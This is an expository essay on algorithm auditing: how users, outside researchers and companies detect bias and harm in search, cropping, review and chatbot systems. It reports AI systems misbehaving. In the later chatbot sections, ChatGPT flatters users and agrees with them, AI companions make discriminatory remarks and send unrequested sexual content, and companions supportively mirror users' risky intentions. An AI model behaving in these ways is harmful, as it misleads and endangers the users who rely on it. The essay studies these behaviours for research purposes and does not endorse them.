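# User-driven and industry algorithm auditing: how users, outside auditors and companies find harmful behaviour in deployed AI systems

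## What an algorithm audit is and who carries one out

In an algorithm audit, people repeatedly query an automated system, record its outputs, and draw conclusions about how it behaves and whom it may harm. Audited systems include those that rank search results, screen job applicants, set credit limits, caption photographs and answer questions. Academics, journalists, hired consultants and the companies that build these systems all carry out audits. Ordinary users do too, sometimes without intending to, when they notice a product treating people badly and start testing it. New York City and the European Union now require audits of certain systems.

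*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) provides the usual definition of an algorithm audit as "a method of repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its ..." to learn about its hidden workings and possible effects on the world. The paper distinguishes audits from the routine testing that software companies do. An audit studies the system, unlike an A/B test, which studies visitors by showing them one of two versions of a page. An audit's result also appears only in aggregate, whereas a test suite passes or fails each case separately. Auditors can work without the company's consent or knowledge.

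### From housing tests to search engines

Government economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the first audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing, as Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) recount in a paper also called *Auditing Algorithms*. An audit study is a field experiment in which researchers take part in a real process and change one attribute at a time. In a well-known 2004 example, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés under white-sounding or Black-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The employers could not consent to the experiment because they did not know about it, and social scientists have accepted this lack of consent because the questions are important.

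In 2012 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched Google for one of her own papers and found an advertisement with the headline "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?" She had no arrest record. A colleague's name brought up a neutral advertisement from the same company. Sweeney then collected the advertisements that Google served for more than 2,000 real names. Those shown for Black names suggested an arrest record up to 25% more often than those shown for white names. The study could not determine why. Advertisers might have targeted the names, or Google's system might have learned from clicks which wording to show. Sweeney found the problem as a user, but unlike most users, she had the training to measure it.

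Auditing a platform differs from auditing landlords because it can single out one company. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually. Google held as much as 98% of the search market in some countries, so an audit of search is in practice an audit of Google. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that such work resembles investigative reporting and that the companies being audited will fight it.

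They sketched five designs:

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and examine it. US regulators made this possible for airline bookings in 1984, after American Airlines had rigged its SABRE reservation system to show its own flights first.
- In a noninvasive user audit, users answer questions about their normal activity on a platform, or share records of it.
- In a scraping audit, a script sends queries to the platform and saves the replies.
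- In a sock puppet audit, computer programs pose as users of different kinds.
- In a crowdsourced audit, people do what the sock puppets would do, for pay or as volunteers.

Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising and doubted that code audits would achieve much. Nobody can tell what a large ranking algorithm will do just by reading its code, and some bad behaviour arises only when the algorithm runs on particular data. However, *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a 2021 review of published audits, named code auditing among the methods that deserved more attention. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, lists it as one of six methods for online-safety regulators, because code can reveal which objective a machine-learning system is optimising.

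In all five designs, a researcher typically picks the question. Even crowdsourced testers run searches someone else chose. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) argues that these methods often fail to find serious problems that users notice quickly once a system is deployed.

### Who runs the audit

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 field scan that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations working in or near algorithm auditing, sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the company being audited. An internal team carries out a first-party audit, a contractor carries out a second-party audit, and an auditor who has no contract with the company carries out a third-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap*, a 2024 paper on European AI audits, makes the same distinctions.

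The classification matters because auditors with more access tend to be less independent. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that outsiders may have to work from public data, while insiders can see internal documents but their independence is open to question. Contractors fall between the two, and their independence can also be doubted. The recruitment company pymetrics hired two researchers, who examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. When the company marketed the published study as a "third-party audit", other researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had paid for the work and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue, another company that screens job candidates, hired a specialist auditing firm and then put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

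People also disagree about what counts as an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the word for reviews in which the auditor has formal access to the system and reaches a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of the leading AI companies, also calls for deep access to inside information. Both are closer to financial auditing than to the résumé experiment. If formal access were strictly required, neither Sweeney's study nor anything a user does would count as an audit.

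Metaxa and colleagues' definition may instead be too narrow, because it treats audits as external evaluations that make no use of inside knowledge. That would exclude code audits and much of what companies do to their own products. Research on user audits has mostly kept the repeated querying but dropped the requirement that auditors be outsiders. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, for example, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023) quote the Metaxa definition but still count industry staff among the people who typically conduct audits. The broader usage seems better for following a problem from a user's screen to the company's engineers, because it counts the work at both ends as auditing.

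### Who steers it

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) separates who runs an audit from who decides what to look for, which may be experts or users. Combining these two options with the three kinds of auditor gives six combinations.

| | Experts steer | Users steer |
|---|---|---|
| First party | Amazon's internal review finds that a planned hiring algorithm discriminates against women, and Amazon drops it | Employees try out their own company's system as users |
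| Second party | Two contracted researchers examine pymetrics's code | A company hires a crowd of workers to test its system |
| Third party | The newsroom ProPublica shows that a criminal risk score wrongly flags Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones | Apple Card customers report that the card often gives husbands much higher credit limits than wives |

Li and colleagues describe the first two user-steered combinations in the right-hand column as possibilities but don't study them. Their four cases all belong in the bottom right-hand cell, where audits have far less structure than expert ones and the participants may not share a goal.

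Some cases fit more than one category. After users found that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm seemed to favour white faces, Twitter published the cropping code in 2021 and offered cash prizes to people who could demonstrate bias in it. Twitter ran the contest and chose the algorithm, but the entrants chose what to test. Deng and colleagues therefore describe a spectrum from practitioner-led to user-led designs, which fits the evidence better than a strict division between the two.

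Three terms for user involvement are easy to run together:

- *Everyday algorithm auditing* means that people detect and question harmful behaviour in the course of their ordinary use of a system. Someone searches Google Images for "unprofessional hairstyles", sees mostly photographs of Black women, and wonders why.
- A *user-driven audit* is one that users start and steer themselves. It often grows out of everyday use, but it can go well beyond it, as when Twitter users composed test images that nobody would otherwise have posted.
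- A *user-engaged audit* is any audit in which users take part, including one that a company designs and runs. Google's AI Test Kitchen, which invited the public to try experimental chatbots and report problems, was user-engaged without being user-driven. So was OpenAI's contest for feedback on ChatGPT.

Researchers do not apply these distinctions very strictly. Li and colleagues count ImageNet Roulette as a user-driven case, although it was an art project whose makers built it to expose the offensive labels that an image classifier gave to people's photographs. Users tested the classifier and shared the results on Twitter, but the makers had already decided which problem the project would expose.

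### Harm and bias

Researchers divide the harms that audits look for into two broad types. An allocative harm denies people a limited good such as money, work or services, for example through a lower credit limit or a rejected job application. A representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group or from leaving the group out. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 large companies. One team's image captioner caused representational harm by often labelling female doctors as nurses. The team traced the error to imbalances in the training data and resolved it by replacing both words with "healthcare professional".

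The division matters in practice because the available metrics mostly fit allocation. An auditor can compare how often different groups are hired or given loans, but has no equally obvious way to measure the harm of a demeaning caption. Holstein's interviewees in web search, chatbots and captioning complained that published fairness metrics did not fit their products. Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) doubt that better metrics would be enough. In *'We can see a savage'* they examine how AI captioning describes archival images of "living ethnological exhibitions", in which organisers put human beings on show, and argue that researchers should look beyond detecting and fixing biases to the history that shapes such descriptions.

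DeVos and colleagues note that some algorithmic harms are not best understood as bias, and that some biases do no harm. The 23 users in their study also tended to see bias and harm as distinct but related. A chatbot that gives everyone the same dangerous medical advice, for example, harms people without favouring any group. Users also disagree about whether a given skewed result is wrong. One web-search team in the Holstein interviews tried to change an image search for "CEO" that returned mostly white men. In user studies, many people objected to the change because they saw the results as a reflection of society and regarded any adjustment as manipulation. An audit can establish that results are skewed, but deciding that the skew is harmful takes a further argument about who suffers and how.

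### Why users might find what experts miss

The case for involving users rests on the empirical claim that they find harmful behaviour that expert audits overlook. DeVos and colleagues set out three reasons that proponents give. First, some behaviour appears, or looks harmful, only in social situations that an outside tester would struggle to simulate. Second, users bring lived experience, whereas a tester without the relevant cultural background may not know where to look or may not recognise a problem. Third, people use products in ways that nobody foresaw. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) argue in *End-User Audits* that expert audits can test only the hypotheses that experts think of. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to generative AI in *WeAudit*. Testers presumably have even more uses to foresee when a system accepts almost any request.

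Image captioning provides the best examples of the argument from lived experience. Customers of one captioning product complained that it recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major celebrities from others. The team could not easily fix this by adding more photographs because, as one developer told Holstein and colleagues, nobody there knew what all of these people looked like. Researchers on everyday auditing describe another captioning team from the same research, whose system labelled mosques and synagogues as churches even after the team had spent months working on bias internally. Noticing that mistake requires no statistics, but it does require someone who thinks to test a photograph of a mosque and cares whether the caption is right.

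Holstein and colleagues also surveyed 267 practitioners, and 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious issues only after deployment, despite having run user studies. One engineer said in an interview that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that some had gone undetected.

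These numbers support the claim less directly than its proponents sometimes suggest, because they show when problems came to light and don't compare users with experts examining the same system for the same length of time. A chatbot researcher in the interviews could recruit eight or ten study participants at a time, while a released product may have millions of users. Some of the users' advantage may therefore come from their numbers rather than their insight. The survey also wasn't a random sample. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts at more than 40 companies and through social media, so people who already cared about fairness may have been more likely to answer. Internal testing does sometimes work. The team that found the mislabelled doctors credited a well-built test set for the discovery.

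Users also miss some problems. Many patterns show only across thousands of queries, and a personalised service shows each person something different. Other problems give users no reason to complain. Sandvig and colleagues recall that Google once placed its own service, Google Health, first for health-related searches, despite public statements that it did not hard-code its rankings. Someone looking up a symptom could be satisfied with the advice on that page. The practice harmed Google's competitors, and it came to light because a researcher, Edelman, went looking for it.

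## How individual users notice and search for harmful behaviour

Most people who come across an odd search result lack Latanya Sweeney's training, and DeVos and colleagues studied how such people investigate it. They followed 23 everyday users through interviews, diaries and workshops between November 2020 and February 2021. They chose participants with varied backgrounds from the 65 people who had filled in a screening form. They invited every man who applied but still had half as many men as women, and no applicant identified as very conservative. These gaps matter because what people find depends heavily on their backgrounds.

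In the first phase, each participant spent about an hour on a video call, searching Google Images and thinking aloud. The researchers asked them to search for pictures of a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding. The researchers already knew that these searches returned skewed results. For example, "thug" returned mostly Black men, and "wedding" returned mostly Western Christian ceremonies. Participants then came up with their own searches that might return harmful results.

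Twenty-two of the participants then kept a 14-day diary of potentially harmful behaviour they encountered online. Each entry had to include a screenshot and a short account of what happened, why it might be harmful and to whom. Finally, groups of three to five met in four workshops. Each group picked an anonymised diary report and wrote it up together for somebody who could act on it.

The diaries produced 160 reports. Participants came across the behaviour in ordinary use in 74 of them and went looking for it in the other 86. They explained why the behaviour was harmful in 126 reports and gave some indication that an algorithm was behind it in 84, of which 77 also explained the harm. Participants seem to have found it much easier to explain a harm than to show what caused it, since 49 reports explained a harm without tying it to an algorithm.

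The participants had just spent an hour looking at biased search results, and they earned $5 for each report, up to $30, so their 74 chance finds don't represent a natural rate of discovery.

### A wedding search from start to finish

DeVos and colleagues sort what participants did into three stages. In *search inspiration*, a person gets an idea of where to look. In *sensemaking*, the person works out what the results mean and whether they are harmful. *Remediation* covers whatever the person does about the problem or wants someone else to do. People move between the stages in any order. The user's knowledge and beliefs and the platform's features ("affordances") influence all three stages.

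In the wedding task, one participant began the process before seeing any results. This person hoped to marry a woman, was sick of seeing straight weddings, and typed "lesbian wedding" as the first search. Others typed just "wedding" and looked at the results. One of them remarked that the weddings all looked Western, but only after spotting a single picture from another culture. Google Images shows many results at once, which made it easier to see how similar the other pictures were. An Indian participant compared the results with personal experience and called them inaccurate for India. A bisexual participant noticed the lack of couples of women. Some noticed that disabled people were absent, which the researchers had not had in mind when they set the task.

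The Indian participant searched for "Indian wedding" instead. This helps one user with one search but doesn't change the results for "wedding". It also returns the user to the first stage with a new query. Twelve participants dealt with the problem themselves in ways like this, by rewording a search, choosing less stereotyped pictures or blocking content that offended them.

Most participants also wanted something from the platform or from society. Seventeen wanted results to be more diverse or more accurate, two aims that can conflict. Sixteen wanted to make other people aware of the problem, and 15 wanted better communication with the platform. One participant asked whom to write to. In a workshop, another proposed giving the group's report to a news agency because developers might ignore a fault that made them money.

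More diversity isn't always clearly better, either. The results for "nagging" mostly showed women nagging men. DeVos and colleagues ask whether adding other groups to a page of unflattering pictures would reduce the harm or extend it to more people.

### Where users get their ideas

The most accidental way to find a problem is to notice a pattern that looks wrong. One diarist saw that Facebook offered "beautiful" as a ready-made reaction only to stories that showed a woman, a feminine figure or a pet. Another participant typed "nagging" and repeatedly saw "wife" among the suggested searches. A third saw an advertisement for entertainment news on Twitter despite following no celebrities. Users need no theory of bias to notice such things, but the platform has to show them enough content to reveal a pattern. They also notice things that are odd but harmless, and the entertainment advertisement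 may have been one of these, a case of poor targeting.

Participants who deliberately looked for harmful behaviour often started from a prejudice they already knew about and checked whether the system repeated it. A computer science student expected a search for computer scientists to return men. Another participant, who remembered the film *The Help*, searched for a maid and expected to see Black women. A third tried "gamer" after conversations with a partner about women in gaming. This gives users a starting point, but it steers them toward problems people already recognise, so errors that don't resemble a familiar prejudice would have to be found another way.

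Eleven participants drew on their own identity, and eleven on their relationships with other people. A plus-size participant noticed that the results for "group of people" lacked larger bodies. The same person, whose partner is Black, said that the "thug" results damage Black families as well as Black men. Another workshop discussed the search "person with disability", which had returned mostly canes and wheelchairs. One participant there recalled that results had also been misleading when they searched for symptoms before a child in the family was diagnosed with autism.

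This is the advantage of lived experience that proponents of user audits describe. But people's backgrounds also affect which harms they overlook. In the results for "beautiful woman", one participant thought every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. A third did not consider all the makeup a harmful bias because they believed women should wear makeup, an opinion they traced to their mother.

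### Testing a suspicion

Once users suspect a problem, they try a different search and compare the results, as fourteen participants did. One searched for "good neighborhood" and then "bad neighborhood". Two others tried variations such as "nagging man" and "men nagging other men", but still could not get the search engine to show men who nag. This method resembles the résumé experiment, except that the user judges the difference by eye.

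Searching for a different word can test a different question, though. The hardest results to interpret in the study were those for "thug". One participant wasn't surprised to see Black men because the word has long had a racial meaning. Another thought that rappers who call themselves thugs might account for some of the results, and a third wondered whether people had reclaimed the word, as they have "queer". If so, the results partly reflect how people use the word. Some participants then searched for "criminal" and "police", which tests whether the association with Black men extends to crime in general but doesn't explain the results for "thug".

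Comparing results with expectations is quicker, and 17 participants did it. One expected "cooking" to show women at home, found that it didn't, and dropped the idea. Others searched for a term because they expected a bias, saw little or no evidence of it, and still concluded that they had been right, which DeVos and colleagues suspect was confirmation bias. Counterexamples did little to prevent this, because people interpreted them in opposite ways. After seeing one or two pictures of a minority, participants sometimes concluded that the page was unbalanced and sometimes that everybody was represented.

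Thirteen participants compared the results with their own perception of reality. This raised the same dispute that Holstein's web-search team had faced over "CEO". One participant held that if all firefighters were white men, a search should show only white men. Another replied, in effect, that the records may themselves be a product of discrimination. Arrest figures for African Americans, for example, partly reflect how institutions treat them. But the same participant thought that a perfectly balanced page would look unreal, and that a glaringly skewed result might usefully remind people of the problem.

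Seven participants went further and based their beliefs about reality on the results they saw. One saw many women and few men in a set of results and decided that the field must be mostly female. This makes the check circular, because participants judge the results against a belief they took from those same results. It is also a harm in itself, and the person affected sees no reason to complain.

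### Folk theories and missing context

Eighteen of the 23 participants offered a *folk theory*, a user's informal explanation of why a system behaves as it does. Four thought Google chose the representation on purpose. Six believed the algorithm was neutral and passed on whatever was in the data. Eight thought the algorithm targeted them individually, and one thought that clicking on some shoes had led the system to classify them as a 40-year-old man. Others blamed the many people typing into the search bar, or their own lack of effort in searching.

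Any of these explanations could be true in a given case, and a user has little way to tell which from the outside. The one they believe still affects how they respond. Someone who suspects a deliberate decision may demand that the company reverse it, someone who blames the data may ask for better pictures, and someone who thinks they searched badly has nothing to report.

The workshops showed how much information a single report lacks. One diarist had searched for "pretty ear piercings" and found only white women in the results. Someone in the group discussing the report thought the screenshot was a jeweller's advertisement, which would have meant that no search algorithm was at fault. Another group examined a complaint that YouTube kept recommending videos by and for men to someone who had searched for game design for beginners. The group wanted to know the user's age and gender, whether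 personalised advertising was on, whether the browser was in private mode, and what the person usually searched for. Without those details, they couldn't tell whether the recommendations reflected a general bias or the user's own history.

Some of this difficulty came from the study's design, because the researchers had removed the reporters' details and the groups could not ask the reporters questions. But an ordinary screenshot on social media has the same gaps. Participants in that last workshop didn't necessarily notice what was missing until they reached the questions on the final form, after discussing the case at length.

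### Who rates what as harmful

If background shapes judgement this much, the outcome of a user audit depends on who takes part. *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with 2,179 people in the United States, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each person saw screenshots of four image searches in random order. Earlier research had identified three as biased, and the other was a neutral search for trees or flowers. Participants rated the harm on a seven-point scale. The table gives the share who chose "somewhat", "very" or "totally" harmful.

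| Participant's group | Only men shown ("doctor" or "professor style") | Only heterosexual couples shown ("weddings" or "romantic couples") | Only white people shown ("babies" or "CEO") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalised gender | 69.1% | 41.6% | 74.5% |
| Other gender | 45.2% | 23.5% | 56.0% |
| Marginalised sexual orientation | 67.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% |
| Other sexual orientation | 56.5% | 27.7% | 61.6% |
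| Marginalised race | 54.9% | 27.6% | 62.9% |
| Other race | 61.6% | 35.2% | 66.2% |

A regression then separated the effects of the different characteristics. Depending on the search, the odds of giving a higher harm rating were roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times as high for people of marginalised genders as for other participants, and 1.25 to 1.84 times as high for people of marginalised sexual orientations. Both groups also gave higher ratings to searches that left out groups other than their own.

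The pattern did not hold for race. People of marginalised races did not rate even the pages showing only white babies or white chief executives as more harmful than other participants did, and they rated the pages of heterosexual couples as slightly less harmful. Kingsley and colleagues speculate that growing publicity about discrimination has made users of every race alert to bias. This fits with every group giving its highest ratings to the all-white pages, but it wouldn't explain why people of marginalised races rated the pages of couples lower.

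People who often experienced discrimination gave higher ratings, as did those with friends or relatives of a marginalised gender or sexual orientation. Familiarity with algorithms made no detectable difference. The study also lists awareness of social bias among the factors that raise ratings, but its estimates look odd for that interpretation, because on two of the three kinds of page the largest effect was for people who described themselves as "not very aware".

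Participants who saw little harm gave their reasons in 108 answers. In 47 of these, they treated the search as a technical matter and reasoned that the system worked because the pictures matched the query. In another 31, they thought the page was diverse enough, often because they had looked only at race. In just 10, they said that the results reflected society, an argument that had been prominent in the interviews. The most common reason for seeing harm, given in 46 of 108 answers, was that the page erased people who exist.

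These findings show how people judge a problem once they see it. The hypotheses are about who is more likely to "detect" bias, but the researchers supplied the screenshots, and the rating scale already called the results a bias. A woman who rates a page of search results showing only male doctors as very harmful might not have thought to search for doctors herself. A higher rating also isn't necessarily more accurate, because there is no agreed measure of the harm.

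### Judging systems that people cannot try

A parent being assessed for child neglect usually can't query the software that the caseworker consults, so most of the strategies above are unavailable. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, studied what people can do with only a description of a system. They gave 110 participants short accounts of 13 public-sector systems, including ones for detecting immigration fraud, allocating housing and monitoring students' performance. Each participant judged up to three systems, saying what the model might be overlooking, how risky a mistake would be, and which groups it might hurt.

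The participants distinguished between systems, rating the risk of a mistake on a five-point scale at 4.33 for immigration fraud detection and 3.20 for optimising renewable energy. Their ratings also rose with the severity scores that the research team had assigned, but only by a little over half a point from the least to the most severe category.

They were less thorough in identifying who might be harmed. In 81.5% of cases they named at least one group on the researchers' list, but on average they named only about 52% of the groups listed. They usually named race and national origin, named gender in half the cases where it was listed, and missed age and parental status more often than not.

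Those percentages measure agreement with the researchers, who may have overlooked things themselves. One system evaluated teaching materials across schools. The researchers gave it the lowest severity score and listed parental status as the only affected characteristic, but participants rated it among the riskiest, at 4.00. Participants may have misjudged it, or they may have considered how a badly chosen curriculum could harm a child.

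Demographic characteristics did not predict the risk ratings. This seems to contradict Kingsley's experiment, but the studies differ too much to compare directly. Rating the risk of a mistake in a government system is a different task from looking at a page that leaves out one's own group, and a sample of around 110 could easily fail to show a moderate effect. Jackson and colleagues also found that 73.6% of participants rejected the idea that AI should decide on objective data alone, which would put the participant who wanted searches to mirror the facts about firefighters in a minority. However, Jackson's participants had just watched a video about AI bias and read model answers from a fictional social worker, so the figure probably overstates public opposition to the idea.

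### When each user sees one private answer

A user who suspects bias can check for it more easily in a page of image results than in a single chatbot response, because the page shows many outputs at once. If an image search showed men and women equally often for "doctor", a page of 20 doctors would be all men about once in a million searches. A chatbot with the same odds would write a story about a male doctor half the time, so a reader couldn't tell from one story whether it was biased. A chatbot could be just as biased as an image search, but to find out, the user would have to make the same request many times and count the results. Tools such as WeAudit help users compare outputs by showing them side by side.

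A single answer can still be bad enough to notice on its own, as DeVos and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the limits of studying image search. Users are therefore more likely to discover insults than skew in conversation. Complaints about AI companions, the chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, fit this pattern. For *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2024) collected 77 posts about discriminatory remarks from seven social media platforms and interviewed 20 experienced users who had tried to correct such remarks. Misogyny appeared in 48 of the posts and bias against LGBTQ+ people in 30. The other categories were appearance, disability, race and social class; in one example, a character threw a disabled user's crutches out of the window during an argument.

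Users are less sure whether milder remarks are harmful. One user told a chatbot character about being born in India, and it replied with a disparaging comment about past dealings with Indians. The user asked on Reddit whether the comment was racist or whether they were overreacting. Users have no second result to look at, so they have to compare their conversations with other people's. When another user complained that a bot had called her character a "low-value woman", the post drew 97 comments, some from people with similar stories.

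The interviewees' folk theories differ from those about search engines, and they influence what people try. Fan and colleagues describe three, which one person may hold at the same time:

- Seventeen of the 20 thought of the companion as a *machine* that reproduces flaws in its data or design. Users who think this way may delete the offending exchange, generate a new reply, write a better one themselves, or give a low rating.
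- All 20 thought of it as a *baby* that other users had corrupted and that better treatment could improve. They reasoned with it, persuaded it gently or got angry.
- Eleven thought of it as a *cosplayer* that was only playing a part. They rewrote the character's description, or stepped out of the story in brackets to ask it to stop.

Users reported that deleting and regenerating replies helped only briefly, and several thought that patient teaching lasted longer. Two argued with a companion for hours, failed to change it, and came away distressed. Another participant's gentle conversations had made a companion milder, but when the same person opened a new account, the character made discriminatory statements again. A language model takes the conversation so far as part of its input, so a user can change the replies within a chat without changing the product for anyone else. This makes auditing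 harder, because the user has fixed the problem only in their own chat, and deleting the exchange destroys the evidence.

Some users make this comparison by hand. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users had worked out ways to detect and counter ChatGPT's sycophancy, meaning its tendency to flatter them and agree with them. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, recommends six countermeasures, including rephrasing the question, starting a new conversation and asking a trusted person. Users had arrived at several of these on their own, and some also told ChatGPT to act as a critical professional. Rephrasing the question or starting a new conversation works roughly like running a second query on a search engine, provided that the user already suspects the first answer.

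Conversation also makes it harder to say who is responsible. In a search the user contributes a few words, but a companion's reply may draw on months of chat, a stored memory and a character the user wrote. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term companion users in November 2025. Several had received sexual or violent material they had not asked for. One user of the app Nomi.AI tried every fix suggested on Reddit, then deleted the companion after two or three weeks. This participant said that when people raised such problems in the forums, the lead developer replied that they must have said something the AI had picked up. A moderator at Replika told another participant that they had probably tried to get around the app's restrictions. The interviews give only the users' side, but users would find it hard to refute such an accusation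 without showing that the same thing happens to people with a different history.

To get that evidence, users have to discuss their experiences with others, which companion users have reason to avoid. One participant in the same study posted a screenshot of a conversation and took it down within two hours because of harassment. Eom and colleagues argue that this stigma cuts users off from shared discussion that might help them judge their experiences. Their participants came from Reddit communities devoted to companions, so the sample misses people who tell nobody.

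Some harmful answers are also pleasant to receive. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Character.AI with nine simulated users in 25 scenarios and classed 35.7% of the replies as harmful. Harm was most frequent when the app supportively mirrored a persona who expressed a risky intention or a harmful belief, rather than when it was openly hostile. A real person in that state would feel they were talking to an understanding friend. Nothing in the reply would break a pattern or defy an expectation, so the strategies that work on a page of wedding photographs would not help them notice the harm.

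In such cases, someone else may have to notice. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 reports, drew on a survey with a separate form on which parents, siblings and partners could describe what had happened to someone close to them. The form includes questions about whether the person had spoken of the AI as conscious or alive, and how their behaviour or emotions had changed since they began using it. A relative can often answer both without having seen the chat.

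## How groups of users test a suspicion in public

A person with one odd result can learn whether it belongs to a pattern by asking other people to try the same thing. This happens quickly on social media, and thousands of people sometimes join in without anyone organising them. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) gathered 15 cases in which users tested systems they relied on, and studied four closely. They started from well-known cases and found the rest by searching news and social media, so their collection leaves out audits that nobody noticed.

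They describe a public audit in four phases:

- *Initiation.* Someone runs into the behaviour, usually by accident. Sometimes many people notice it separately at about the same time.
- *Awareness raising.* Those who noticed it tell other people, who pass it on.
- *Hypothesising and testing.* People propose explanations and try the system out to see which of them hold up.
- *Remediation.* The press covers the problem, someone takes legal action, the company changes the system, or users find a way to repair the damage themselves.

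People move back and forth between these phases, and some audits stop after the first or second. Awareness raising is the main thing groups add to what individual users do. It improves the testing because people with different photographs, accounts and backgrounds can all test one person's suspicion.

Shen and colleagues also compare cases along three dimensions. *Expertise* ranges from that of a professor such as Sweeney to that of shop owners who knew only how to advertise online. *Collectiveness* measures how far people build on each other's work, so a thousand people complaining separately would score low. *Organicness* measures how far users start and direct the audit without an outside organiser. ImageNet Roulette, for example, began as its makers' art project but became more organic when users started discussing their results.

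### Yelp and Booking.com

Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, uses an algorithm to filter out reviews that may not be genuine. As early as 2011, small business owners suspected that the company was using this filter to sell advertising. Many said that after they turned down a call from Yelp's sales team, their good reviews disappeared and bad ones moved onto the recommended page. They compared their experiences on Yelp's own discussion forum. Some users there suggested instead that the filter removed reviews by people who had no profile picture, few friends or a history of very short reviews. Owners checked their filtered reviews for these features, and reviewers visited businesses and posted reviews to see whether they would appear.

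Booking.com, a hotel reservation site, asked guests to mark several aspects of their stay and calculated an overall score from these marks. Guests who gave the lowest mark for everything expected a score of 0 or 1 out of 10 and got 2.5. The site gave them no way to talk to each other, so they tried different combinations of marks on their own and warned other travellers in the text of their reviews.

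The Yelp owners attracted far more attention than Booking.com's users but proved much less. They filed nearly 700 complaints, which Shen and colleagues describe as lawsuits but *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) describes as reports to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. The lawsuits that owners did bring failed for lack of scientific evidence. Booking.com's users were right about the scores, and a researcher who had found the same problem by chance confirmed it in a formal audit, but the case got little publicity. Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1 and let guests choose the overall score. Shen and colleagues think these changes were probably an indirect result of the users' complaints.

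Shen and colleagues suggest that audits have more impact when people work together. That fits the publicity these two cases received, but whether users could prove their suspicion seems to have depended on what they could control. A Booking.com guest chose every input and saw the output, so one person could show that the lowest possible marks produced a score of 2.5. A business owner on Yelp saw only what happened to their own business. If Yelp calls many businesses and filters reviews all the time, some owners will lose good reviews soon after refusing to advertise, just by coincidence. To rule that out, someone would have had to compare owners who refused with owners who accepted or never got a call.

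Shen and colleagues distinguish between *instance-based* and *comparison-based* auditing. When Google Photos labelled a photograph of Black people "gorillas", that one instance was enough to show the harm, and nobody needed to check how often white people got the same label. Sweeney's advertisement became evidence of discrimination only after she compared it with the advertisements for many other names. The Yelp owners' claim also needed a comparison, but they had only a large number of instances.

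### Two faces in one picture

Twitter users came much closer to a proper comparison in September 2020. Since 2018 Twitter had used a machine-learning model to crop photographs for timeline previews. The model divided each picture into a grid and gave each point a *saliency* score, which predicted how likely people were to look there. It had learned to make these predictions from recordings of eye movements. Twitter then cropped the picture around the point with the highest score.

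On 18 September, a PhD student called Colin Madland posted on Twitter about a Black colleague whose face Zoom kept failing to recognise. His screenshot showed both men side by side, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who is white. He flipped the picture to swap their positions and posted it again, and the preview still showed him. Shen and colleagues point out that he was already thinking about racial bias in software, which may have made him more likely to notice the cropping.

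Another user then designed a test that many people copied. It used one very long picture with the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at one end, Barack Obama at the other, and a large blank space between them. No preview could fit both faces, so the algorithm had to pick one, and it picked McConnell. The user also posted a version with the two men's positions reversed, in case the algorithm favoured one end of the picture, and it picked McConnell again. Somebody suggested that the colour of the ties might explain the result, since McConnell's was red and Obama's was blue. The user swapped the ties, and the algorithm still picked McConnell.

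Other people varied the background, contrast, number of faces and range of skin tones, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs. An engineering lead at Twitter joined the discussion and said the cropping algorithm did not use facial recognition, which ruled out one possible explanation.

These are real experimental controls that people without formal training can understand and repeat. But they all use one pair of photographs, and the two politicians also differ in expression, glasses and lighting. Li and colleagues quote a user who proposed darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's to separate skin colour from everything else. Having more people repeat the test with the same two photographs doesn't help, because the algorithm always crops the same picture in the same way.

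One user ran 92 trials, pairing photographs of lighter- and darker-skinned people from a standard research collection. The algorithm favoured the Black faces, but with 92 trials, chance alone can easily move the result ten percentage points either way.

### What Twitter found when it measured

Twitter had tested the model for bias before releasing it. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes how the company put two faces into one image, recorded which of them contained the highest-scoring point, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups, such as white and Black people. The company found no racial or gender bias. Its test had much the same design as the users' test, but 200 trials were too few to reliably detect a modest bias. If the algorithm had chosen the white face 54% of the time, the test would have missed this about four times in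 five.

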